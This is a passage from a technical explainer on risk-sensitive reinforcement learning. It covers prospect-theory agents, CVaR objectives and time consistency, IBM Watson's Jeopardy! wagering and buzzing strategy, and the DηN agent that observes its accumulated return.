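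- The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the algorithm sorts their returns.
- For an episode that ends in a gain, the algorithm divides the utility between zero and the final return into slices. It multiplies each slice by the slope of the weighting function at the fraction of episodes that did better than that slice. Losses go through a matching calculation.
- The sum of the slices is the episode's score. The algorithm then changes the policy's parameters to make the episode's actions more or less likely, in proportion to that score.

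If the agent doesn't distort probabilities, the score is U applied to the return. The method doesn't need a Bellman equation, but it can converge to a policy that is only locally optimal.

An earlier method, from *Cumulative Prospect Theory Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2015), perturbs all the policy's parameters at random and estimates from simulated episodes how the objective changes. Lepel and Barakat compared a version of it with their own method on square grids with sides of 3, 5 and 9. The earlier method did worse as the grid grew, but grid size had little effect on theirs.

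They also ran their algorithm on the example in which gambling 20% of the time is best. It came close to that policy with large batches but gambled too often with small ones, because a few episodes give a poor estimate of the top 10%.

### Whether the trained agents respond to losses

The simulation that comes closest to human behaviour has two separate problems, each with a single choice. In the first, the agent chooses between a certain gain of 2 and an even chance of 0 or 5. In the second, the same amounts are losses. Lepel and Barakat trained three kinds of agent, with five runs each. The agent that maximized expected reward gambled over gains and took the certain loss, choosing the option with the better average each time. The agent with a risk-averse exponential utility chose the certain amount in both problems. Only the prospect-theory agent took the certain gain and gambled over losses.

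The utility curve, with an exponent of 0.6, is enough on its own to explain that result. A certain gain of 2 has a utility of 1.52, while the gamble has an average utility of 1.31. For losses, both values are negative, so the gamble has the higher utility. The result confirms that the algorithm finds the policy that scores best on its objective.

The experiment doesn't show an agent changing its behaviour after a loss, because each episode ends after one choice. We can redescribe the second problem as one in which the agent has already lost 5 and chooses between winning back 3 for certain and an even chance of winning back 0 or 5. But the certain amount in the first problem is 2, so the two problems don't offer the same choice from different starting scores. Each agent also learned only one of the problems, so no single policy had to distinguish a good score from a bad one.

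The larger simulations are less relevant to the question. In the traffic and electricity tasks, the utility was linear and only the probability weighting varied. The more risk-averse weighting led a car to avoid a congestion-prone city centre and a household to keep more electricity in its battery until the end of the day. Another task used a grid with a risky square that gave a reward of 1,000,000 with 1% probability and −1,000 otherwise. The prospect-theory agent headed for that square more often than an agent with an exponential utility. The square's average reward is 9,010, though, so an agent could favour it without overweighting small probabilities.

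In a Bitcoin trading task, Lepel and Barakat varied the reference point. A lower reference point gave higher prospect-theory values, but this would happen even with identical trades, because more of each return counts as a gain. Most of the networks in these experiments received only the current state, and a few also received one previous state. They could not have learned a general rule for gambling after losses, except where the current state revealed the accumulated return.

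One experiment by Lepel and Barakat does give the agent a gain or loss before it chooses. The agent receives +1 or −1 at random, then chooses between a certain 1, an even chance of 0 or 3, and nothing. They trained one policy that could use the reward received so far and one that could not, with 20 runs each. The policy that used this reward achieved a higher value with a prospect-theory utility, but the two did equally well with an exponential utility, as the theory predicts.

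The prospect-theory agent in this problem should become more cautious after a loss. With the usual parameters and no weighting, the utilities are:

| First reward | Certain 1 | Even chance of 0 or 3 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.84 | 2.19 | Gamble |
| −1 | 0 | −0.20 | Certain 1 |

After a loss of 1, the agent can break even by taking the certain reward. After a gain of 1, it stays ahead even if the gamble gives its worst result. Choosing correctly at both scores is worth 1.10 on average, compared with 0.99 for always gambling and 0.92 for always taking the certain reward. The experiment shows that access to the score helps, but Lepel and Barakat reported only the overall values, not how often the trained policy gambled after each first reward. Their simulations therefore don't measure how a loss changes an agent's willingness to take the same gamble.

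## Objectives about the worst outcomes, and consistency over time

Cumulative prospect theory gives extra weight to both the best and the worst outcomes, but designers of safety-critical systems often care mainly about the worst. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) gives the example of planning a short surgical path to an organ without passing too close to an artery. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR), which banking regulations also use, is a common objective for such problems. An agent that maximizes the CVaR of its total return takes different risks depending on the return it has accumulated so far. It may also reach a point where its own plan no longer looks best.

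### The average of the worst outcomes

CVaR at level α is the average return over the worst fraction α of outcomes. Suppose the return is equally likely to be −6, 4, 16 or 26. At α = 0.5, CVaR is the average of −6 and 4, which is −1. At α = 1 it is the mean, 10, and as α approaches 0 it approaches the worst possible return, −6.

CVaR is very sensitive to rare disasters. *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (Shapiro and Li, 2026) proves that an arbitrarily small change in the probabilities can shift CVaR by any amount. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of losing 1,000,000 lowers CVaR at α = 0.05 by about 20 but hardly affects the *value-at-risk*, the return at the edge of the worst 5%.

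CVaR isn't an expected utility, because whether an outcome counts among the worst depends on all the other outcomes. But it equals the maximum of a simple expression over a cutoff v:

CVaR(G) = max over v of { v − (1/α) × E[max(v − G, 0)] }

The expectation is the average shortfall below the cutoff v. For the four returns above, a cutoff of 4 gives 4 − 2 × 2.5 = −1, which is the CVaR, while cutoffs of 0 and 20 both give −3. The cutoff that gives the highest value lies at the edge of the worst fraction.

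If v is fixed, the expression is the expected value of an ordinary utility function:

U(x) = v − (1/α) × max(v − x, 0)

This function rises linearly with slope 1/α until x reaches v, then stays flat. For each v, a planner can therefore run the usual backward recursion on the augmented state, then pick the v with the best result. In Pires and colleagues' terms, the cutoff is a target, and the agent starts with a stock of −v. The recursion solves the problem for every starting stock at once, so the planner then only has to search over one number. Moghimi and colleagues apply this two-stage method to a wider family of objectives, each of which is a maximum over a starting stock.

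### Caution near the cutoff

With v fixed, the agent's local risk attitude depends on how far its accumulated return is from v. The table shows when the agent accepts a last bet that wins or loses 10.

| Accumulated return | Accepts if the chance of winning exceeds |
|---|---|
| 10 or more below v | 50% |
| 5 below v | 66.7% |
| 2 below v | 83.3% |
| From v to just under 10 above it | Refuses unless a win is certain |
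| 10 or more above v | Indifferent |

When every outcome lies below v, utility is linear across the outcomes, so the agent is risk-neutral. When the agent is below v but a win would take it past that cutoff, the excess adds no utility while a loss counts in full, so the agent needs better odds to accept the bet. When every outcome lies above v, the bet doesn't affect the agent's utility.

This agent takes more risks when it falls behind, but at its last decision it never prefers a bet that loses on average, however far behind it is. By contrast, a soccer team that is a goal down in the last step, and cares only about winning or tying, accepts much worse odds.

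As with a threshold objective, a designer can remove this indifference by adding a second goal, for example by mixing CVaR with the mean. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) includes this mixture in its broader class of risk measures. With α = 0.5 and a 10% weight on the mean, the slope of the utility is 1.9 below v and 0.1 above it. The agent is risk-neutral far below and far above v, and at v it accepts the ±10 bet if the chance of winning exceeds 95%.

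### A first reward of 0 or 10

Suppose α = 0.5 and an episode has two steps. The first step gives the agent 0 or 10 with equal probability. The agent then chooses between a sure 3 and a gamble with equal chances of −6 and +16. The gamble has a mean of 5. There are four plans that don't randomize:

| Plan | Possible totals | CVaR | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take the sure 3 | 3 (50%), 13 (50%) | 3 | 8 |
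| Always gamble | −6, 4, 16, 26 (25% each) | −1 | 10 |
| Gamble only after 0 | −6 (25%), 13 (50%), 16 (25%) | 3.5 | 9 |
| Gamble only after 10 | 3 (50%), 4 (25%), 26 (25%) | 3 | 9 |

The best plan gambles after 0 and plays safe after 10. The worst half of its episodes consists of the 25% that end at −6 and half of those that end at 13, averaging 3.5.

The cutoff for this plan is 13. After a first reward of 0, the sure option leaves the agent 10 short of the cutoff. The gamble leaves it either 19 short or past the cutoff, for an average shortfall of 9.5, so the agent gambles. After a first reward of 10, the sure option brings the agent to exactly 13, while the gamble has an average shortfall of 4.5, so the agent plays safe. A planner searching over cutoffs would find that those from 3 to 12 give an objective value of at most 3, 13 gives 3.5, and 14 gives 3.

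No policy that ignores the first reward can do better than 3. Randomizing doesn't help, because for any cutoff, a mixture's expected utility lies between the expected utilities of the plans it mixes.

### Three ways to apply CVaR over several steps

The best plan depends on judging the episode as a whole. An agent can also apply CVaR again at each step, and it can do this in two ways. The neuroscientists Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, distinguish three forms:

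- *Precommitted CVaR* is the CVaR of the whole return, as seen from the start of the episode.
- *Fixed CVaR* starts afresh at every step. The agent applies the same α to the distribution of all the rewards still to come.
- *Nested CVaR* works backwards. It replaces the last reward with its CVaR, adds the reward before it, takes the CVaR of that sum, and continues to the start. For three rewards, this gives CVaR[R₁ + CVaR[R₂ + CVaR[R₃]]].

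In the 0-or-10 problem, the precommitted agent follows the best plan. The fixed and nested agents always take the sure 3, because at the second step the gamble has a CVaR of −6. Neither needs to know its score, because adding z to every outcome adds z to the CVaR and leaves the ranking of the options the same.

The fixed and nested agents agree here, but they can differ when more steps remain. The fixed agent considers the full distribution of future returns, whereas the nested agent reduces each later state to a single number that is already pessimistic. For the plan that gambles only after 0, those numbers are −6 and 13, and the worst half of them is −6, so the nested agent has in effect considered the worst half of the worst half. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) describes this compounding as a drawback of the nested approach.

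*Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, a companion paper by Gagne and Dayan (2021), gives an example in which the nested CVaR and the CVaR of the whole return differ widely. Each of four stages gives +1 with probability 90% and −1 with probability 10%. At α = 0.15, one stage has a CVaR of −0.33, so the nested CVaR over all four is −1.33. The CVaR of the whole return is +1.25, because four losses in a row are extremely rare. Adding more stages lowers the nested value and raises the whole-episode value.

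In a more extreme case from Gagne and Dayan, a nested agent with α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. The loss of 5 occurs only after four unlucky transitions in a row, each with a 10% chance. At each transition, the agent considers only the worst 10% of outcomes, which leaves just the unlucky branch.

### Good luck and bad luck in a gridworld

Gagne and Dayan simulated the three forms in a grid with a lava pit along the bottom row. The agent starts in the bottom left corner and has to reach a goal on the right, but it sometimes moves in an unintended direction. The nested agent goes straight to the top before crossing. The precommitted agent takes a riskier route at first, then stays further from the pit near the end. The fixed agent is less cautious than the nested one, and it doesn't become more cautious towards the end.

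The precommitted agent's behaviour reverses the *house money effect*, in which gamblers take more risk with money they have just won. Gagne and Dayan explain this reversal through a changing risk level. Suppose the agent starts with α = 0.3 and every step carries a 5% chance of death. Out of 100 episodes, the worst 30 include the 5 that end at the first step. The other 25 are among the 95 survivors, so an agent that survives the first step has to concentrate on the worst 25/95, or 0.26, of what can still happen. This fraction falls to 0.22 after another safe step and keeps shrinking as the agent survives.

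Nesting is therefore not always more cautious than precommitment. If the agent earns 1 for surviving three such steps, the nested value at α = 0.3 is 0.58, and the precommitted value is 0.52. *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)* reports the same ordering for a task where each pump of a balloon earns money but may burst it. Anyone still pumping has had only good luck, so the precommitted risk level keeps falling.

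Bad luck raises the precommitted agent's level, α. In one of Gagne and Dayan's examples, α starts at 0.1 and exactly 10% of episodes lead to an unfavourable state. These episodes are the worst 10%, so α rises to 1 in that state and the agent should maximize its average return. It can take a certain 0 or a gamble that gives a return of 1 with probability 90% and −2 otherwise. The precommitted agent gambles. The fixed agent also plans to gamble at the start, but when it reaches the state, it calculates that the gamble has a CVaR of −2 and takes the 0.

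A second gridworld shows the effect of bad luck on a longer journey. The agent starts at the top left. It earns 3 for reaching the goal on the right, loses 2 for quitting on the left and loses 15 if it falls off the bottom. Moves to the right are twice as likely to slip downwards as moves to the left. At α = 0.18, the nested agent quits at once. The fixed agent sets out for the goal but turns back if it slips to a lower row. The precommitted agent heads for the goal from every square, even in the bottom row, where an agent starting with the same α would try to quit.

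The cutoff formula explains this persistence. The precommitted agent's choices fit a cutoff of 3, the highest return available, so every outcome is at or below the cutoff and the agent is risk-neutral. If the alternative is a certain loss of 2 and there is no discounting, it should continue as long as its chance of falling is below 5/18, or about 28%. An agent that applied α = 0.18 afresh would continue only if the chance was below 5%.

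In this gridworld, the agent earns nothing until it leaves, so luck affects its position but not its score, and its policy doesn't need to track accumulated return. The 0-or-10 problem better illustrates when the score matters, because the agent has the same options after the first step, whatever its outcome.

The gridworld results are calculated policies rather than observations of people. Gagne and Dayan also fitted a CVaR model to the choices of 792 people in a two-stage task, and it described about 40% of them better than a model based on averages did. All three forms of the CVaR model gave equivalent results, so the data can't show whether people's caution depends on their earlier luck.

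### Why a planner shouldn't track the risk level instead

Because the risk level changes, a planner can instead add the current α to the state in place of the accumulated return. This is attractive because α always lies between 0 and 1, while the accumulated return can be any number. Gagne and Dayan calculated their precommitted policies with a method of this kind, which other researchers published in 2015.

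Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, proved that the method can miss the best policy, however finely the planner divides the risk levels. The method correctly evaluates a fixed plan, but it can fail when the planner uses it to choose a plan. Gagne and Dayan's precommitted policies may therefore not be exactly optimal, though the survival example doesn't depend on the method.

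The method fails on the 0-or-10 problem. The worst half of the best plan contains half of the episodes that began with 0 and half of those that began with 10, so the risk level stays at 0.5 after either reward. But at a level of 0.5 the agent would refuse the gamble. During planning, the method settles on a level of about 0.85 after a first reward of 0. At that level it rates the sure 3 and the gamble as equally good, and it predicts a CVaR of 4.54, which no plan can achieve. If the planner breaks the tie in favour of the sure 3, the agent gets a CVaR of only 3.

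The error arises because the method lets the agent choose its action after learning which outcomes will count as the worst, when the action helps determine which outcomes those are. Hau and colleagues note that planning with accumulated reward doesn't have this flaw. Godbout and Durand add that in some problems no single policy based on risk levels is best for every starting α, and they recommend training a separate policy for each level a designer wants.

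### A changing attitude and an inconsistent plan

An agent is *time-consistent* if it would still choose its original plan when deciding afresh later. An agent can be time-consistent even if its risk attitude changes with its score. In the 0-or-10 problem, the precommitted agent gambles at one score and refuses the same gamble at the other, but it planned to do both. Its plan remains the best one at the second step as long as it keeps the cutoff at 13.

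The agent abandons the plan if it recalculates the cutoff. After a first reward of 0, the best cutoff for the rest of the episode is 3, and with that cutoff the agent prefers the sure 3. An agent with an ordinary utility function doesn't have this problem, because it has no cutoff to recalculate. Its function U stays the same throughout the episode, even if its willingness to gamble changes at every step.

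A stricter definition of time consistency applies to the objective. *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation* (Ruszczyński and Zhang, 2025) states it for costs. If two plans incur the same cost now, and one looks at least as good from the next step onwards whatever happens, then it must also look at least as good now. Whole-episode CVaR violates this condition. Suppose two plans both play safe after a first reward of 10, but after a first reward of 0 one takes the sure 3 and the other gambles. The plans are equal after the 10, and taking the sure 3 looks better after the 0, yet the plan that gambles looks better at the start.

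Under some standard assumptions, any objective that satisfies the condition must have the nested form. If the risk at each step also depends only on the current state and what can follow it, some Markov policy is optimal, and the agent can ignore the return it has accumulated so far.

Shapiro and Li explain that an objective can rarely be both nested and stated directly in terms of the total return. *Coherent* risk measures, including CVaR, satisfy a standard set of axioms. Among those that depend only on the distribution of outcomes, only the expected value and the worst case have both properties. These correspond to CVaR at α = 1 and in the limit as α approaches 0. Exponential utility also has both properties if rewards aren't discounted, but it isn't coherent.

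Whether a plan is time-consistent also depends on the criterion the agent uses to judge it later. *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures* (2026) cites a 2016 result that whole-episode CVaR is consistent, under technical conditions, if later decisions use a CVaR with a suitably changing α. In the 0-or-10 problem, if α were above 0.85 after a first reward of 0 and below 0.85 after a first reward of 10, the agent would still judge the best plan to be best after either reward. More generally, Shapiro and Li construct suitable later criteria for any plan that no other plan uniformly beats. Calling a plan time-consistent is therefore not very informative unless the later criterion was fixed in advance.

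### Should the past matter?

People often say that bygones are bygones, and that a rational agent should look only at what lies ahead. As an argument against tracking the score, this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent can't change the rewards it has already received or the risks it has already taken.
2. It should judge each action only by what that action can bring about.
3. Two agents in the same state, with the same time left, can bring about the same things.
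4. Therefore they should choose the same action, whatever their scores.

Nobody disputes the first premise. An agent with a utility for total return can also accept the second, but it has to reject the third, because its actions bring about totals, and two agents with different scores can reach different totals. Suppose two gamblers each owe $6, and one has $4 while the other has $1. Winning $2 would let only the first settle the debt. The two should treat the same bet differently, and neither is dwelling on the past by doing so. If the state includes the score, the third premise is true, but the conclusion then covers only agents with equal scores.

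This reply isn't enough to defend precommitted CVaR. Suppose two agents each have a total of 0, use α = 0.5 and face the choice between the sure 3 and the gamble. One has just missed a first reward of 10 on a coin toss, and the other never had a coin toss. The first agent gambles, because its cutoff is 13, while the second takes the sure 3. Both can reach the same totals, and they differ only in what the first agent would have had if the coin had landed the other way.

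An expected-utility maximizer never behaves like this, because its preferences are *separable*, meaning that the value of what happens in one branch doesn't depend on what would have happened in another. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) asks whether rationality requires separability, using an example from the economist Maurice Allais.

A lottery draws one of 100 tickets, numbered 1 to 100. If the ticket is from 90 to 100, the player can take $1 million or a gamble that pays $5 million on ten of those eleven tickets and nothing on the other. Tickets 1 to 89 pay $1 million in one version of the lottery and nothing in the second version. Asked before the draw, many people choose the sure million in the first version and the gamble in the second. Once they learn that the ticket is among the last eleven, the two versions offer the same choice. A player who then considers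 only the remaining outcomes will choose the same way in both versions, and so will go against one of the preferences they stated before the draw.

In 1988, the economist Peter Hammond used such cases to argue for expected utility. In his view, a rational agent should always choose the best of the options still open, and should also end up doing what it would have chosen if it had settled everything at the start. Under some technical assumptions, only an expected-utility maximizer can always do both. The fixed CVaR agent meets the first requirement, and the precommitted CVaR agent meets the second.

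The 2018 paper replies that each requirement assumes the agent has a different aim. An agent that wants the best prospects from now on has no reason to honour an old plan, while one that wants to have faced the best prospects at the outset has no reason to choose the best option still open. Neither aim supports both requirements, so failing one of them doesn't by itself make an agent irrational.

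Another objection is that the fixed agent can lose money for certain. If it foresees that it will refuse the gamble after a first reward of 0, it should be willing to pay up to 0.5 at the start for a device that forces it to gamble, because the device raises its CVaR from 3 to 3.5. If it pays, it always ends up with less than an agent that follows the same plan without paying. The 2018 paper considers this kind of argument more promising, but replies that an agent which cares only about outcomes could simply carry out the plan without adopting separable preferences.

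On the other side, Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989) defends agents that take past risks into account. In a passage that the 2018 paper quotes, Machina argues that a risk that an agent took but that did not come about is "gone in the sense of having been consumed", not in the sense of being irrelevant.

How convincing this is for CVaR depends on who receives the outcomes. A designer who runs the 0-or-10 problem 1,000 times gets the results of both branches. The worst 500 totals average about 3.5 if the agent follows the best plan and 3 if it always plays safe, so the designer has a good reason to want the gamble after a 0. Someone who goes through the episode only once and draws the 0 gets nothing from the other branch, and so has a much weaker reason to gamble, unless keeping to a plan has value in itself.

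### What it costs to ignore the past

A designer can avoid the problem by choosing an objective that lets the agent ignore its score, but each such objective involves a trade-off. The table shows the results for the 0-or-10 problem, where a plan that uses the score achieves a CVaR of 3.5.

| Objective | Choice at both scores | CVaR of the total | What the designer gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | Gamble | −1 | Any aversion to risk |
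| Worst possible return | Sure 3 | 3 | Any regard for how likely the outcomes are |
| Exponential utility | Depends on its strength | 3 or −1 | A risk attitude that changes with the total |
| Sum of separate utilities | Depends on the utility | 3 or −1 | Control over the total |
| Fixed CVaR | Sure 3 | 3 | Plans that the agent will carry out |
| Nested CVaR | Sure 3 | 3 | A clear statement about the total return |

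Fixed CVaR is the hardest of these to justify. *Beyond CVaR* points out that, in general, the resulting policy is optimal neither for the whole episode nor for the nested objective. The main advantage of fixed CVaR is that it is easy to add to an agent that already predicts distributions of returns.

Nested CVaR gives the agent a consistent objective, but *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that nested measures are hard to interpret. One reason is that their value depends on when the agent receives information. An agent that always gambles in the 0-or-10 problem ends with −6, 4, 16 or 26, each with probability 25%. If a single draw decided the total, its nested CVaR would be −1. If the agent learns the first reward before the second, the nested CVaR is −6, even though the possible totals and their probabilities are the same.

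Kubler, Selden and Wei (2026) describe a broader conflict of this kind in *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk*. For general choice problems, standard models can't combine time consistency, separate attitudes to time and risk, and indifference to when uncertainty is resolved.

The sensitivity to timing can also discourage an agent from gathering information. *Depth or Description?* (2026) tested nesting in a planner that can investigate before it acts. At a strict risk setting, nesting raised the average of the worst results by 0.024 to 0.040, though the smaller gain was barely distinguishable from zero, and lowered the overall mean by 0.027 to 0.037. With only mild risk aversion, nesting could make the worst results worse. New information makes the planner's later valuations vary, and nesting penalizes that variation, so the planner investigated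 less and took bold actions unprotected.

Keeping the dependence on the past means that the planner has to store the score and the agent has to stick to a cutoff that no longer looks best from its current state. The designer also has to decide when an episode begins. If a new episode started just before the second step of the 0-or-10 problem, the precommitted agent would take the sure 3 every time.

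## Trained agents that observe their score

A planner that knows all the probabilities can calculate when an agent should gamble. A trained agent has to learn this from experience, and it may not learn to use its score even when it receives the score as an input. Lepel and Barakat's experiments did not establish how often their agent gambled after a gain or a loss. Tests of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and of a deep network that receives its stock as an input come closer to measuring this.

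### What would show the shift

An experiment directly shows that accumulated return changes an agent's risk-taking if the agent responds differently to the same gamble at two different accumulated returns, with the same state and time left. The returns must differ because of what happened earlier in the episode. If the agent behaves differently only because the designer gave it another target, the experiment shows that a preset target controls its behavior.

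Evidence about preset targets is still relevant, because a network that receives only the state and the stock acts the same way whether the designer set the stock or earlier rewards produced it. But most tests change the stock only at the start of the episode, in a single starting state, so they don't show how well the network uses its stock in the states it reaches later.

An agent may also change its behaviour after a loss because all its actions have become equally good and its program picks among them at random. This is a response to the score, but it isn't a preference for more or less risk.

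### How Watson valued a score

On the television quiz show *Jeopardy!*, three contestants compete to answer clues. A correct answer adds the clue's dollar value to the contestant's score, and a wrong answer subtracts it. Three clues per game are Daily Doubles, which only the contestant who selected them may answer. Before seeing the clue, that contestant bets at least $5 and at most their whole score, or somewhat more if their score is low. All three contestants can bet on a final clue, and the highest score wins.

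*Analysis of Watson's Strategies for Playing Jeopardy!* (Tesauro, Gondek and colleagues, 2013) describes how Watson made these decisions. In its practice games, Watson maximized its chance of winning, which is a threshold objective whose target changes with its rivals' scores.

A neural network estimated this chance from the three scores and from what remained to be played, such as the number and total value of the remaining clues. Tesauro and colleagues trained it by reinforcement learning over millions of simulated games. Watson's opponents in these games were statistical models of human contestants, based on about 3,000 past episodes. The simulator predicted that Watson would win 72.4% of 55 practice games against former champions, and Watson won 70.9%.

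The network's output, V, is an estimate of the continuation value. For each possible bet on a Daily Double, Watson calculated

p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

where p is its chance of answering correctly. A separate model estimated p from the number of earlier clues in the category that Watson had answered correctly and incorrectly. As Tesauro explains in *Watson’s wagering strategies*, the program ran this calculation for every legal bet, so its wagers were often not round numbers.

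### A leader that bets most of its score

In one practice game, Watson had $11,000 and its rivals had $4,200 each when it found a Daily Double early in the second round. It had answered all four earlier clues in the category correctly, so its estimated chance of answering the Daily Double correctly was at the maximum of 75%. The bet with the highest estimated chance of winning the game was about $9,300, or 85% of Watson's score.

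A leader who followed the usual rule of thumb would play safe here. But at 75% confidence, each dollar staked gains 50 cents on average, and most of the round was still to come. To see how far the bet should go, consider raising a bet b by one dollar. The chance of winning the game changes by about

p × V′(score + b) − (1 − p) × V′(score − b)

where V′ is the amount by which one more dollar raises the chance of winning. When b is close to zero, the two slopes are nearly equal, so a larger bet helps if p is above 50%. As b grows, a dollar becomes less valuable at the higher score than at the lower one. At the best bet the two terms cancel, so with p = 75%, an extra dollar is worth three times as much at $1,700 as at $20,300.

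Tesauro and colleagues also calculated the best bet at other confidence levels. It was the $5 minimum at 45% and the full $11,000 at 85%. Because they kept the scores fixed, the comparison shows that the bet depends on confidence but not how it would change after a gain or loss. It also shows that an agent trained only to win may risk most of a large lead.

Watson actually bet $6,700 because the team had added two limits on risk: a penalty for bets that made the chance of winning depend heavily on whether the answer was right, and a cap on how far a wrong answer could lower that chance. In simulations, the smaller bet reduced Watson's overall chance of winning only from 76.6% to 76.4%, but raised its chance of winning after a wrong answer by more than 10 percentage points. Watson answered correctly, but a wrong answer would have left it with $4,300, still $100 ahead of its rivals.

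An agent that maximizes only its chance of winning, and treats its estimates as correct, would not use these limits. The team added them because the network, the simulator and the confidence model could all be wrong. Over a whole game, the limits lowered Watson's chance of winning by about 0.3 percentage points.

### What the win rates measure

Tesauro and colleagues compared three ways of betting on Daily Doubles in simulated games:

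| Betting method | Games won |
|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 61% |
| Neural network with a fixed confidence | 64% |
| Neural network with a confidence for each category | 67% |

These are large gains for a decision that Watson faced only about 1.5 to 2 times per game. But they don't measure the value of observing the score, because the hand-written rules used the score too. Those rules were designed to extend a lead or catch up without letting Watson fall below certain important scores. The first improvement came from replacing them with the network's estimates, and the second from more accurate estimates of the odds of each bet.

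The network made its largest errors near the end of the game, when small differences in score can matter most. A contestant can at most double their score on the final clue, so a leader with more than twice the second-placed score can guarantee a win. Contestants call this a lockout. The network underestimated Watson's chances of reaching one, so Watson sometimes bet too much.

The true values can be irregular. In one practice game, Watson had $19,800, its rivals had $14,300 and $13,000, and four clues worth a total of $2,400 remained. Watson's chance of winning first peaked at a bet of around $3,000, which would keep it in the lead even after a wrong answer. The chance began to climb steeply at $6,400. If Watson won that bet and then answered all four clues correctly, it would have $28,600, exactly double its closest rival's score. The chance kept rising until the bet reached about $12,000,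 then fell.

The team therefore stopped using the network for bets near the end of the game and had Watson simulate many continuations from the actual position instead. This reduced the average loss per bet, relative to the best bet, from 0.6 to about 0.25 percentage points of winning chance. About half of the remaining loss came from the deliberate limits on risk.

### Leaders and trailers

Tesauro and colleagues also used simulation to judge human contestants' bets. They calculated the best bet on the last Daily Double in each of more than 2,200 past episodes, assuming an average chance of a correct answer for a clue in that row of the board.

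| Contestant's position | Average human bet | Average recommended bet |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | $2,590 | $5,380 |
| Trailing | $3,120 | $6,970 |

The recommended bets were 30% higher for trailing contestants than for leaders, even though leaders have more money to bet. One would expect this from a contestant who cares only about winning. Human contestants also bet more when trailing, but both groups bet less than half the recommended amount. Betting too little lowered a trailing contestant's chance of winning by roughly 5 percentage points per bet, compared with 1 to 2 points for a leader.

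These averages don't show one player changing its attitude to risk after a gain or a loss. The leading and trailing players were in different games, with different scores, categories and numbers of clues left. The recommended bets also came from simulating each position, not from the trained network.

### When to buzz

Watson made a similar decision when it chose whether to buzz on ordinary clues. Buzzing is like betting the clue's value, but staying silent is also risky because a rival may answer instead. For most of the game, Watson buzzed if its confidence was above about 50%, whatever the score. In its later practice games, it calculated a new confidence threshold for each clue once five or fewer were left. It used an approximate form of backward recursion, with exact calculation one clue ahead and simulation for the rest of the game.

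Tesauro and colleagues studied how this threshold depends on Watson's score. In their example, one $2,000 clue remains before the final clue, and the rivals have $13,000 and $6,600. Watson should buzz when its confidence is above 12% if it has slightly less than $13,000, but only above 65% if it has slightly more. On average, Watson loses $1,520 by buzzing at 12% confidence and gains $600 by buzzing at 65%.

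This is the clearest example of the shift in Watson's play. Only Watson's score differs, while the clue, the rivals' scores and the time left are the same. Watson should accept a bet that loses heavily on average when it is just behind the leader, and refuse many favourable bets when it is just ahead. But the program calculated these thresholds by planning, so they don't show that a network learned the pattern.

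Leaders shouldn't always be cautious, however. In one game, Watson had $28,000, its rivals had $13,500 and $12,800, and the last clue before the final one was worth $800. If Watson stayed silent, the second-placed rival could avoid a lockout only by answering correctly. The same would be true if Watson buzzed and was wrong, because its remaining $27,200 would still be more than twice $13,500. If Watson was right, it would be certain to win, so it had nothing to lose by buzzing, however low its confidence. But when a wrong answer is the leader's only way to lose, Watson stays silent however confident it is, as Lenchner notes in *Knowing what it knows*.

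A contestant's best attitude to risk can also change while their own score stays the same. In another practice game, Watson had $25,200 and a human champion had $12,800 when the last $2,000 clue came up. A correct answer would have given Watson a lockout, so the champion had good reason to try to answer first. Watson buzzed first, answered wrongly and fell to $23,200. The champion's $12,800 was still more than half of that, which was enough to stay in contention. A correct answer would not have improved his chances on the final clue, but he buzzed anyway, answered wrongly and fell to $10,800, which gave Watson the lockout.

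For the televised match against the champions Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in 2011, the team changed Watson's objective to maximizing its chance of finishing first plus half its chance of finishing second. A larger bet is then worthwhile only if it raises the chance of coming first by more than it raises the chance of coming third. A trailing program with this objective has less reason to take desperate risks, because finishing second still has value. On the last five clues of the match, Watson was already certain to win, so buzzing and staying silent had equal value in its calculation.

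### A deep network with its stock as an input

Pires and colleagues built a more general agent, called DηN and pronounced "din". It extends DQN, an agent that learned to play Atari video games from screen images, and a later version of DQN that predicts distributions of returns instead of averages. DηN chooses an action as follows:

- One part of the network processes an image of the current state. A separate layer processes the stock, and the network adds the two results together.
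- For each action, the network outputs 100 or 128 possible values of the remaining return, spread evenly from the worst outcomes to the best.
- The agent adds its stock to each value, applies the utility function and takes the average. It picks the action with the highest average.

Suppose the utility equals the final stock if it is negative and is zero otherwise. The network predicts a return of 1 for a safe action and an even chance of 0 or 4 for a risky one. With a stock of −3, the safe action leaves −2, while the risky one leaves −3 or +1, for an average utility of −1.5, so the agent gambles. With a stock of −1 and the same predicted returns, the safe action leaves zero, while the risky one has an average utility of −0.5, so the agent plays safe.

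The agent has to experience many levels of stock during training to act well at all of them. Pires and colleagues therefore started each training episode with a random stock, between −10 and 10 in their small test environments, and they describe this randomization as essential.

### Reaching a preset total

The first tests used the utility −|x|, which rewards the agent for finishing with a stock as close to zero as possible. In a four-by-four grid, one corner gave a reward of 2 and another gave −1. Pires and colleagues set eight targets between −8 and 7, and the same trained network came within 0.15 of each on average. Some of the error probably arose because discounting made the exact target impossible to reach. When they used totals the agent had already produced as targets, it came within about 0.03 every time.

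A second grid had no negative reward and a discount factor of one half, so the agent could reach a smaller total by waiting before it collected the reward of 2. For a target of 0.25, the stock starts at −0.25 and doubles at each step without a reward, to −0.5, −1 and then −2. Collecting the 2 then brings the stock to zero. The agent reached all five targets in this test, to two decimal places. It could do this by observing only its stock, without keeping track of time.

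The same method worked less evenly in the Atari game Pong, where each point won or lost is a reward of 1 or −1:

| Target return | Average return |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.26 |
| 2 | 1.90 |
| 1 | 0.88 |
| 0 | −0.23 |
| −1 | −1.03 |
| −2 | −2.06 |
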